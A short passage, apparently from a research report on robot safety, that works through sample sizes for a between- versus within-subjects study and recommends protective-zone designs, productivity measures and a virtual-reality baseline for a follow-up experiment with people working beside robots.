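n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/d² ≈ 112

people in each of two separate groups. If everyone tried both kinds, and each person's two times had a correlation of 0.8, about 23 people in total would be enough. Half of them would have to start with each kind, because participants in the puzzle experiment became more than 20% faster with practice.

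Such a study should include a static zone, a stopping shield and a shield that permits harmless contact. Researchers should measure what the person and the robot produce together, since measuring idle time alone can miss a delay for the person. They also need a better comfort questionnaire and participants who do this kind of work for a living. A fast robot without any protection would be a useful baseline, but putting people beside one would be unethical. Researchers could simulate it in virtual reality instead, although the experiment with the factory vehicle suggests that people may feel less safe there than beside the real machine.
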